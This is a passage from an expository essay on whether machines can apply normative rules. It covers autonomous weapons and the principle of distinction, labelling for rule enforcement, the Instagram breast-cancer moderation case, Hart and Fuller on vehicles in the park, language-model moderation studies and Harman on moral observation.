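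But a sign doesn't always match the status it is meant to indicate. A dam has the same protection with or without orange circles, and a soldier who falls unconscious is protected from attack though still in uniform. Visible signs are also hard to rely on when armed men farm by day and fight at night, or when a farmer carries a rifle to guard his animals. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, uses the term "proxy indicators" for the contours, features and gestures by which a weapon's sensors would represent human beings.

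The law sometimes treats cases that look the same in opposite ways. It is illegal to shoot a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but airborne troops have no such protection as they descend. According to Melzer, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives the same truck and load from a factory to a port is not. An army may still attack the truck on its way to the port, but it must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. Large groups of fleeing refugees can block a road and delay an army as effectively as villagers who block it to help insurgents escape, but only the villagers are taking a direct part in hostilities.

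A machine could use other inputs in these cases, such as a map of the front or a report that an aircraft is on fire. The third condition concerns the objective purpose of an act and generally not the thoughts of the person performing it, because the experts almost unanimously thought that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives during a military operation. This makes the test easier for both soldiers and machines, but judging the purpose of a roadblock still requires knowing who is retreating, who is pursuing them and where the road leads.

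Surrender is a harder case because raised hands are a message that is easy to fake. For this reason, the Protocol prohibits pretending to surrender in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy, and treats this as perfidy, a betrayal of the enemy's trust in the law. A weapon that held its fire whenever it detected raised hands would be easy to deceive, and one that ignored the gesture would kill people who had surrendered. Briggs's robot had the same problem with its operator, since it could accept or reject what it was told without understanding the operator. A weapon that looked for two raised hands could also miss a real surrender by a man with a broken arm. A person's status can change while a weapon is on its way, and the Protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection.

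### Sharkey's three missing components

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thinks machines cannot apply the principle of distinction as well as human soldiers can, and that states should ban machines from choosing whom to kill. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he identifies three things robots lack.

They lack adequate sensing. Cameras, infrared detectors and lasers may show that something is a human, but he thought they could show little else, especially from the air or when the target was moving. He observed that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. His example of a weapon that discriminates poorly is the Israeli Harpy. It detects a radar signal, checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly and, if it isn't, dives into it. The Harpy cannot tell whether the radar belongs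 to an anti-aircraft station or stands on the roof of a school.

Robots also lack a usable definition of a civilian. The law does not define civilians in enough detail for a programmer to write a procedure that a computer can follow. Finally, robots lack what Sharkey calls battlefield awareness or common sense. A man running towards a checkpoint with a bundle in his arms might be carrying a bomb or an injured child, and a soldier uses what he knows about people to guess which. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, though he admitted that, as a scientist, he could not rule out a surprise.

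The first two points have weakened since 2012. Sharkey expected that even limited visual discrimination in narrow conditions might take up to fifty years, but ordinary software can now tell a uniform from a football shirt in a clear photograph. Engineers also no longer need to define "civilian" in code, because a classifier can learn from labelled examples. But somebody still has to label the examples, and the correct label for the truck driver depends on where he is going and why. A version of Sharkey's second point still holds, because the facts that make someone a civilian are often missing from the picture.

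### Arkin's frightened soldiers

Ronald Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he admits that no machine will behave perfectly in battle, but is convinced that machines can behave better than human soldiers do.

His evidence about people comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. The survey also found that 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Respondents who were very angry were about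 twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

A robot would not be angry, but Arkin thinks it matters more that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who waits to find out whether a stranger is armed may die, so he has a strong reason to shoot first. A robot could wait, even at the risk of being destroyed. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from many sources faster. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

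The Vincennes case supports Arkin well, because frightened people got a relevant fact wrong that the instruments had recorded correctly. The survey supports him less than it seems to, because the failures it describes are of will or values. A man who kicks a prisoner knows that the prisoner is not fighting, and someone who wants to treat all noncombatants as insurgents has not mistaken them for insurgents. Replacing the soldier with a machine might remove these failures, but that would not help the machine identify noncombatants.

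Arkin lists perception of combatant status among the "daunting problems" that remain. His later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, adds recognising people who are *hors de combat*. He has in mind robots for narrow situations in wars between states, far in the future, rather than for the counterinsurgencies then typical of war. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

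Sharkey's main complaint is that Arkin's software leaves the hard part, identifying who is who, to other systems that have not yet been developed. It is a "back-end system" that cannot itself distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". One component has a variable called guilt, which rises each time the robot commits an ethical violation and stops the robot from firing when it reaches a threshold. A human has to tell the robot that it has committed a violation. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat, and objects that words such as "guilt" and "compassion" lead readers to credit the machine with abilities it doesn't have.

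### What would count as evidence

Sharkey argues that no one has shown that a machine can distinguish people on its own as well as human soldiers can. He knew of no result suggesting that this would ever happen, and thought nobody should rely on it in the meantime. Arkin would accept a comparison of how often robots and soldiers break the laws of war in similar circumstances. If robots did so less often, he thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them, however imperfect they were. In reply to arguments like Sharkey's, he says that claiming something cannot be built does not make it true.

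Some of Sharkey's allies come close to Arkin on the standard itself. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* appears on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign that Sharkey helped to found. It concedes that the principle of distinction cannot require machines to be perfect, because humans cannot be, and that it cannot forbid a responsible commander to take some risk of a mistake.

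The comparison would need error rates for both soldiers and machines, and Arkin's material contains neither. The survey did not measure how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter. His prototype had run only in simulation, where the programmer decides who is a civilian. A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same realistic cases, including ambiguous ones with independently established answers. It would also have to reproduce the soldiers' fear, which is central to Arkin's case and difficult to induce ethically.

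Another reply is that critics have misunderstood the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle forbids combatants to target civilians or attack indiscriminately, and that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armies develop and use them. If that is right, a commander might lawfully send a weapon that cannot recognise civilians to a place where there are none, since the commander would be making the distinction. But the commander would have to be right that no civilians were there, and the weapon would still encounter soldiers who were wounded or wanted to surrender.

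Better recognition would not answer every objection. Sharkey also objects that a robot cannot be accountable for a wrongful death, and that it may be impossible to decide which people should be accountable instead. Arkin agrees that the machine has no moral agency, but thinks people can be held responsible under existing law. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow finds the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings stronger than critics have acknowledged. But he argues that autonomous targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, an objection that would apply even to a robot that never misidentified anyone. He acknowledges that the strongest version of this objection depends on regarding the robot itself as doing the killing.

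### Ninety-five per cent accuracy in a crowd

Suppose a town has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and a classifier is right about 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. It flags 95 of the fighters, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 civilians as fighters, or 495 people. Only 16% of the 590 people it flags are fighters.

These figures are invented. Half of the pain alarms in the hospital example were false for the same reason. The effect is stronger here because fighters are rarer in the town than pain was on the ward. The table gives the results of the same calculation under other assumptions.

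| Assumption | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fighters, 95% accuracy | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The same, with a second independent check of everyone flagged | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| 100 fighters, stricter threshold that finds half of them and flags 1 civilian in 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 9,000 fighters, 95% accuracy | 8,550 | 50 | 99% |

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's, but they usually won't be. If the classifier mistook the farmer with a rifle for a fighter because of the rifle, it will probably do so again.

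The stricter threshold represents Arkin's cautious robot. Because the robot can wait, its designers can accept that it misses half of the fighters so that it flags far fewer civilians, which is an advantage over a frightened soldier. But one flagged person in six is still a civilian. The last row shows why Arkin wants to confine such machines to wars between states. When nearly everyone on the battlefield is a soldier, a mediocre classifier looks excellent, though it may be no better at identifying which of the 9,000 soldiers are trying to surrender.

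Under the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 16% chance that he is a fighter surely leaves doubt. It is less clear whether a 99% chance does. The treaty contains no number, and Britain declared when ratifying it that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains. An engineer has to set a threshold, but she can't work it out from labelled photographs, however many she has, because the choice depends on how many civilians an army may risk killing by mistake.

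### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful. The Protocol prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this rule proportionality.

None of the main terms in the proportionality rule refers to anything visible. Civilian harm is a forecast, though a camera can at least help with it by counting the people nearby. Military advantage is also a forecast, and it depends on a plan. A bridge may be vital tonight because reinforcements will cross it, and worthless tomorrow when they have gone, though it looks the same on both days. "Excessive" compares the two forecasts, which have no common unit. Unlike a person or a uniform, an excessive attack has no typical appearance.

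For Sharkey, the easy problem is reducing the harm from an attack already decided on, by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well, and the hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Software was already helping the US military with the easy problem in 2012. In his example, 200 children are at a school close to the target, and the software's choice of bomb reduces the number killed from 200 to 50. The software does not address whether to attack, which Sharkey considers a qualitative and subjective decision that an accountable human commander has to make.

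Humans have no precise method for weighing military advantage against injuries to civilians either. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war-crimes tribunal at The Hague thought it unlikely that a human-rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the two the same relative weight. A program trained on commanders' past decisions would only copy the commanders' standard, as Bennett and Maruyama's agent copies the majority's, so the lawyer would want it trained on different data.

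### The weapons talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When they reviewed the treaty in 2021, they failed to agree on binding rules and sent the subject back to a group of experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

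The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

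Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations but did not get the required consensus. Support is wider at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The ICRC cites a committee resolution of October 2026 in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

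National policy has also mostly stopped short of a ban. A US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 restricted certain classes of lethal robot so tightly that Arkin called it close to a "quasi-moratorium". The 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or prohibit weapons that select human targets.

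Weapons with some autonomy are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, with varying degrees of human oversight. Their accuracy is hard for outsiders to assess because the attacking army usually keeps the sensor records, and the person attacked, who could have explained what he was doing, may be dead. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said a manual check of several hundred of its selections had found it right about 90% of the time, a figure that has been widely quoted. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

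That figure is not an independent measurement, and Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people still approved the attacks. Lavender reportedly worked from surveillance data, so the case is also poor evidence about perception. If the figure is correct, one in ten of the people selected had only a loose connection with the groups or none. But the check was for membership, and under the ICRC's guidance a member of such a group who has no continuous combat function is still a civilian, so the proportion of lawful targets could have been below 90%.

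The ICRC regretted the outcome in Geneva. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would remove much of the classification problem described here, because a weapon that may attack only tanks does not have to identify which people are fighters. It would still have to detect anyone nearby, and somebody would still have to judge whether the risk to them was excessive. The problem of recognizing surrender would also remain, since a tank's crew may want to surrender.

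## Rule-breaking in photographs

A weapon's camera can record a man perfectly without showing the fact that makes him a lawful target. Rules about appearance should be easier to enforce by camera. If a school bans short skirts, a photograph can show the banned skirt. A dress code states the descriptive pattern it prohibits, whereas some philosophers doubt that moral concepts follow any such pattern. An engineer could therefore train a classifier to recognise short skirts and add one line of code that labels anyone wearing one as having broken the rule.

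In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared this shortcut with the judgments of people who had read the rule. The shortcut gave different answers, usually finding more violations. The researchers suspect that developers routinely build rule-enforcing software this way, because labels for plain features are cheap and often already exist. Few companies disclose how they obtained their labels, so this is hard to confirm.

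### Describing and judging the same pictures

The researchers made up rules for four settings and collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each. An object broke the rule if it had any one of three features.

| Dataset | Objects | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
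| Meal | Photographs of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Photographs of dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comment | Comments from online forums | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

They avoided features that depend on someone's intentions or need expert knowledge, which gave the shortcut a good chance of working. For example, the dress code does not mention "sexually provocative" clothes, and the meal policy does not mention allergens.

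The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group, the describers, never saw the rule. They answered yes or no to whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation to produce the *descriptive labels*. The other group, the judges, read the rule and decided whether the object broke it, which gave the *normative labels*. They then marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty describers and twenty judges assessed each object, and nobody did both jobs for the same dataset.

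### How often the two groups disagreed

Suppose 12 of the 20 describers find at least one forbidden feature in a photograph, but only 8 of the 20 judges think the outfit breaks the dress code. The violation rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. In the actual results, the describers' answers gave a higher average violation rate in all four datasets, by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The judges also reported the individual features less often than the describers in 11 of 12 cases.

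Many objects were easy to judge. Nobody is likely to think that a buttoned shirt, long trousers and a suit jacket break a dress code, whichever question they answer. The researchers therefore also tested each object separately. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but for only 3.5% of the comments. Since the test can flag up to 5% of objects by chance, the 3.5% is no evidence of a gap for any particular comment, though the groups' verdicts on comments still differed on average. Significant differences were most common where the describers disagreed among themselves, occurring for 63% of the meals that divided them most.

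The researchers chose objects in which at least one feature was arguably present. Borderline cases are probably rarer in a real canteen or office, so the experiment is better evidence that the gap exists than of how often it would affect anyone.

### Why the judges were more lenient

The vagueness of the features doesn't alone explain why the judges so consistently found fewer violations. People disagree about how short a "short" skirt is, but if vagueness were the only cause, about the same share of each group should have called a given skirt short.

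The judges also knew what the rule was for. An outfit might show little skin for a beach but a lot for an office. To test whether this knowledge affected the labels, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the context, such as an office or school for the clothes, but still asked only about features. The third group's labels differed significantly from the judges' in every dataset. For meals and dogs, knowing the context made no significant difference to the descriptions. For comments, the share with significantly different verdicts rose from about 4% to 10%.

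The researchers also checked the wording and order of the questions on part of the data. They found no significant difference between asking if an object broke the rule and asking if it complied, or between judges giving their verdict before and after assessing the features. These checks make both explanations less likely, although the smaller sample could have missed a modest effect.

Some of the gap may come from the line of code. If a describer wrongly reports each of three features in 10% of innocent photographs, and these errors are independent, she will report at least one feature in about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). A judge who forms one overall impression has fewer chances to make this mistake. This can't explain the whole gap, because the judges also reported nearly all the features less often when each was counted separately.

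Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the judges gave the object the benefit of the doubt. A wrong verdict may harm somebody in a way that a wrong description does not. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 60% chance that a skirt counts as short. If she is describing the skirt and minds both kinds of mistake equally, she should answer "short". If she is judging the wearer and thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she should accuse the wearer only when the chance is above two-thirds. She therefore calls the skirt short but does not accuse the wearer, because she sees the same skirt in both cases but requires more evidence for an accusation.

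This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. In Zewe's *Study*, an MIT News article, Balagopalan calls it a hypothesis, and the researchers say they would like to repeat the experiment with experts such as doctors and lawyers. If the explanation is right, engineers might be able to keep descriptive labels and require stronger evidence before their software reports a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues are more pessimistic because they consider normative judgement a holistic process that does not divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. They also found that objects with the same descriptive score often had quite different normative scores, and a single change of threshold would not correct this.

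Research on content moderation bears indirectly on this explanation. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports a study of 448 Arabic Facebook posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten people per post judged whether it broke Facebook's standards and whether, in their own opinion, it should come down. They would have left up about 12% of the posts that they thought broke the standards, so people can recognise a violation and still oppose the penalty. In the 2023 experiment, a judge who thought that a comment was technically obscene but should stay could spare it only by answering that it did not break the rule. Some answers that look like leniency about the facts may therefore reflect disagreement with the rule.

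Paul Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently in an earlier paper, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They contrast "descriptive" labelling, which encourages people to express their own beliefs about, for example, what is hateful, with "prescriptive" labelling, which asks everyone to apply one set of guidelines. Balagopalan and colleagues would call both descriptive, because both ask whether a text is hateful, not whether it violates a policy.

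### Models trained on each kind of label

The researchers then trained standard image and text models on either the descriptive or the normative labels, and tested them on new objects. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the human judges' verdict. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and reported more false violations in all four settings.

Using the wrong kind of label reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.54 percentage points, while using a larger model raised it by 2.12. The comparison for comments is less certain because the text models' results varied considerably between runs.

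The test favours normative labels by design, because it treats the judges' verdicts as the right answers. A headmaster who preferred the harsher model because he thought the judges too soft would be choosing a different standard. The extra violations would not show that the model described skirts more accurately. If the aim is to reproduce the decisions people make when they apply a rule, the normative labels are the better measure. Both models had the same photographs, which is awkward for supporters of perceptual grounding. More pictures with descriptive labels would teach a model to describe skirts more reliably, but would not remove the gap.

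### The breast-cancer post

In October 2020 someone in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram as part of a national breast-cancer campaign. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook, Instagram's owner, had trained an automated classifier to find nudity, and the classifier removed the post.

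The classifier correctly detected nudity in the photographs. But Facebook's rule on adult nudity allowed uncovered female nipples in health-related situations and gave "breast cancer awareness" as an example. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021), the system failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the picture. The Board, which Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, found that the exception clearly covered the post.

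Part of this failure was perceptual, because Facebook's system missed a fact that software able to read Portuguese would have found in the image. The rest was in how the system got from the facts to a verdict. It treated nudity as sufficient for removal, although the rule written by Facebook's staff did not. The code in the 2023 experiment, by contrast, matched the written rule.

The rules that users saw were also inconsistent. Instagram's short guidelines prohibited nudity, and the longer version allowed pictures of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention cancer awareness. The exception for cancer awareness appeared only in Facebook's Community Standards, which the company said also applied to Instagram. A careful human labeller with only Instagram's guidelines could have reached the same wrong verdict as the software.

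The user appealed, but Facebook said it noticed the mistake only after the Board selected the case. It restored the post in early December, after the October campaign had ended. Facebook then asked the Board to drop the case and argued that it did not matter whether a person or a machine had removed the post. The Board disagreed, partly because users deserve an explanation and an effective way to appeal. It also pointed out that Facebook treats male and female nipples differently, so errors in enforcing this rule mainly affect women.

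Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, deny that the removal was an isolated incident. They partly blame the policy itself, which removes nudity by default and makes few exceptions. If they are right, a classifier that applied the whole written rule correctly would still remove pictures that should stay up.

### No vehicles in the park

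Nobody can write an exception for every case in advance. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed this problem in a 1957 lecture, using a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He thought general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart's main aim was to defend the core. Hart thought some American scholars had studied so many difficult appeals that they underestimated how often the law is clear.

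A rule's purpose can settle borderline cases. If a park bans vehicles to protect people on foot, a toy car is harmless and a fast electric bicycle probably is not. If the ban is meant to keep the park quiet, the electric bicycle may be acceptable and a noisy toy may not be. Even if a classifier identified each of these objects perfectly, its user would still have to know the rule's purpose to judge whether a photograph showed a violation.

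The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagines local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck still runs, so it is plainly a vehicle, but it would not disturb the quiet or endanger people walking past. Fuller argued that ordinary cars are easy cases only because they would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have.

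He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. An accurate sleep detector would flag only the passenger. A judge might sensibly convict only the man with the blanket, since the law was surely aimed at people like him.

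The breast-cancer post was an easier case than any of these because the rule already contained the exception. But suppose the user had posted the same eight photographs with no words except the name of a clinic. The rule's text would not settle the case so clearly, and a moderator would have to consider its aims. Facebook said that some people are sensitive to nudity, and that a ban helps to stop people sharing sexual images of children or images of adults without their consent. The Board saw no sign of non-consensual images in the real post, so the moderator would have to weigh the discomfort of viewers who might find the pictures upsetting against the chance that a woman recognises a symptom early.

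Hart would not have been surprised that a classifier needs this help, since he observes in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that situations do not come to us already labelled as instances of a rule. Yet he had a good reason to defend the core, meaning the cases that a rule's wording clearly covers. A park-keeper who reconsiders the purpose of a ban on vehicles at every gate will be slow and unpredictable, and may favour his friends. Wording that people can apply without much thought makes them less dependent on his moods.

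The third group in the labelling experiment had some idea of the rule's purpose, because the researchers had told them the clothes were for an office or school, but their descriptions still led to different verdicts from the judges'. Knowing a rule's purpose and needing strong evidence before accusing someone therefore appear to be separate parts of judging, and a system could have either without the other.

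### The case for classifiers

Supporters of automated moderation can reasonably reply that no platform could employ enough people to check everything. Meta, formerly Facebook, estimated that it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted. The Oversight Board itself accepts that automation is essential for detecting possible violations. It also thinks automated removal may be necessary for child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent, since these can do irreparable harm before a moderator sees them.

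Human moderators are also inconsistent. In the study of Arabic posts, assessors applying the same written standards agreed about violations with a kappa of only 0.522, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fixed classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture, which is fairer to users than a decision that depends on which moderator is on duty. But it also repeats its mistakes, so a fault in recognising Portuguese text could affect thousands of posts before anyone notices.

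Human review of doubtful cases is meant to combine these advantages. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), the company improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, this sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed. At a minute each, reviewing them would take about 42 hours, which is very little work for a company of Meta's size. The figure counts the items sent for review, not how many the reviewers then restored or left up, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes they corrected.

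A system must also account for uncertainty about whether an exception applies. Meta says it uses manual review when it is less confident that its automation is accurate. But a good nudity classifier would have been highly confident, correctly, that the Brazilian photographs showed nudity. Sending only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed this one, because the uncertainty was about the exception. Meta's improvement helped by also looking for evidence of the exception. The Board recommended further safeguards that do not depend on the system's confidence: human appeals, regular audits of a random sample of removals, and published figures on how many automated decisions reviewers reverse.

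Classifiers probably help most with rules about things that have a recognisable appearance. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compares the removal of different kinds of content in a set of 80,000 labelled posts. Adult content and scams disappeared at higher rates than neutral posts, but hate speech did not, even when it was violent. One would expect this if nudity is easier to detect than contempt. However, the difference cannot be attributed to perception alone, because adult content and scams often come from automated accounts, which platforms may remove for other reasons, and companies may give hate speech a lower priority.

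### Moderation with language models

A large language model can take a written policy as part of its input, so a moderator can add an exception for breast-cancer awareness by writing a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new labels. In January 2025 Meta announced that it had begun using such models to give a second opinion on some posts before it took action. It estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals had been mistakes. A few months later, it reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. But Meta had also relaxed some rules and stopped searching automatically for many minor violations, so the drop cannot be attributed to the language models alone.

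Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. They wrote short stories about four rules, including a ban on vehicles in a park. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers.

| Case | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
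| A woman brings a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled man brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A woman brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A man has lunch with a friend | No | No |

People and models rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the character had broken the rule. Both wording and purpose affected the ratings of the 115 human participants and of every model, and wording generally had the larger effect. Some of the stories were written after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised published answers to them. In a second experiment, the ratings of four newer models correlated closely with the human ratings, with a median correlation of 0.91 and a lowest of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The pattern held after changes to the instructions and a reversal of the rating scale.

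These results are an advance on a nudity detector with one line of code. But the stories were written, and each one stated the rule's purpose and the relevant facts. A model moderating photographs has to find the dog, notice the harness that marks it as a service animal, and often guess why the restaurant made the rule. The experiments show that it can probably weigh these facts much as people do once it has them.

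People also find it difficult to apply a detailed policy to images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) introduces a test that varies the written policy, so an image may be acceptable under one version but not another. Human reviewers who were given the policy and told to ignore their personal preferences still misjudged some well-labelled images when a small clause changed the correct answer. Replacing a nudity classifier with a model that reads policies therefore removes one source of error but adds another, although people can inspect and correct a written clause.

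Language models also become more lenient in some conditions. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether scenarios broke the 57 rules in its version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The models reported violations of a rule less often when the prompt contained all 57 rules than when it contained only that rule. This resembles the human judges' leniency but may have a different cause, since both prompts asked for a verdict on the same rule. The models may overlook details in a long prompt. A platform that tests a model on one rule at a time could therefore overestimate how many violations the model will find when given the whole rulebook.

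Finally, a model's answers vary less than people's. In the first experiment by Nunes and colleagues, the typical spread of human ratings for a case was 1.16 points on the seven-point scale, about twice that of GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' settings to match human variation as closely as possible. Steadier answers are useful when the correct verdict is clear, but for a guide dog in a restaurant or a borderline post, they can hide that reasonable people disagree. A moderator who sees only the model's verdict would then have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

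## Cruelty and negligence

Most people apply the words "cruel" and "negligent" with some confidence, though nobody has written a list of the features that make an act cruel or negligent. Cruelty is often visible, because one person is suffering while another causes the suffering and carries on. Negligence is a failure to take the care that one ought to have taken, and it has no typical look. For example, a surgeon who has forgotten to count the swabs closes a wound with the same movements as one who has counted them.

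### Harman's burning cat

If you turn a corner and find some children pouring gasoline over a cat and setting it on fire, you do not have to work out that this is wrong. Harman (1977) writes in *Ethics and observation* that "you can see that it is wrong". But he asks whether the wrongness itself causes your reaction or the reaction only reflects your upbringing.

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman accepted that people can see wrongness, because he thought all observation depends on what the observer already believes. To see children burning a cat, you have to know what children, cats and gasoline are and what fire does to an animal. Somebody with moral views can see that the act is wrong in the same way, by forming a moral opinion as a direct result of looking. These opinions can count against a principle. If someone believes that a doctor should always save the greater number, their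 immediate horror at cutting up one healthy patient to provide organs for five others is a reason to reconsider that belief.

Harman argued that scientific and moral observations differ in what explains them. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Her training partly explains this thought, but a good explanation also includes a proton that made the trail. If her training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence for protons. To explain your reaction to children burning a cat, we need to mention the children, the gasoline, the fire and your moral sensibility. We don't seem to also need the fact that the act is wrong, since its wrongness doesn't affect what anyone sees. Even if the children burned the cat *because* it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief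 was true.

Harman concluded that your reaction to the children is evidence about you, and apparently not about any moral fact. He thought this was a reason to take seriously the view that there are no moral facts, but not proof of it.

A trained classifier fits Harman's description very well. If it returns "wrong" for a picture of the burning cat, the picture and the labels on its training examples fully explain the answer. In seventeenth-century Paris, crowds burned live cats on midsummer bonfires for entertainment, and a classifier trained on that crowd's labels would have approved of the picture. But Harman explains the human reaction in much the same way, so his argument does not show that people have something the machine lacks. If he is right, when a person and a classifier agree about the cat, their agreement shows only that they have had similar teaching.

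The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon objected that wrongness does make a difference to what we believe. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) explain his argument. The children's act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. If it had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitously cruel, so the children would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and you would not have thought it wrong. Somebody who doubts that there are moral facts will not accept the first step, because it is itself a moral claim. An engineer who does accept it has some reason for optimism, since a detector of gratuitous cruelty would also detect one kind of wrongness. However, the detector would have to distinguish gratuitous pain from pain that serves a purpose, such as the considerable pain a vet may cause when setting a cat's broken leg.

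### What Audi thinks we perceive

In *Moral Perception Defended* (2015), Robert Audi, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, defends the idea that people literally perceive wrongness. He first distinguishes moral perception from merely perceiving something that is wrong. For example, a dog can see a stabbing without seeing its wrongness.

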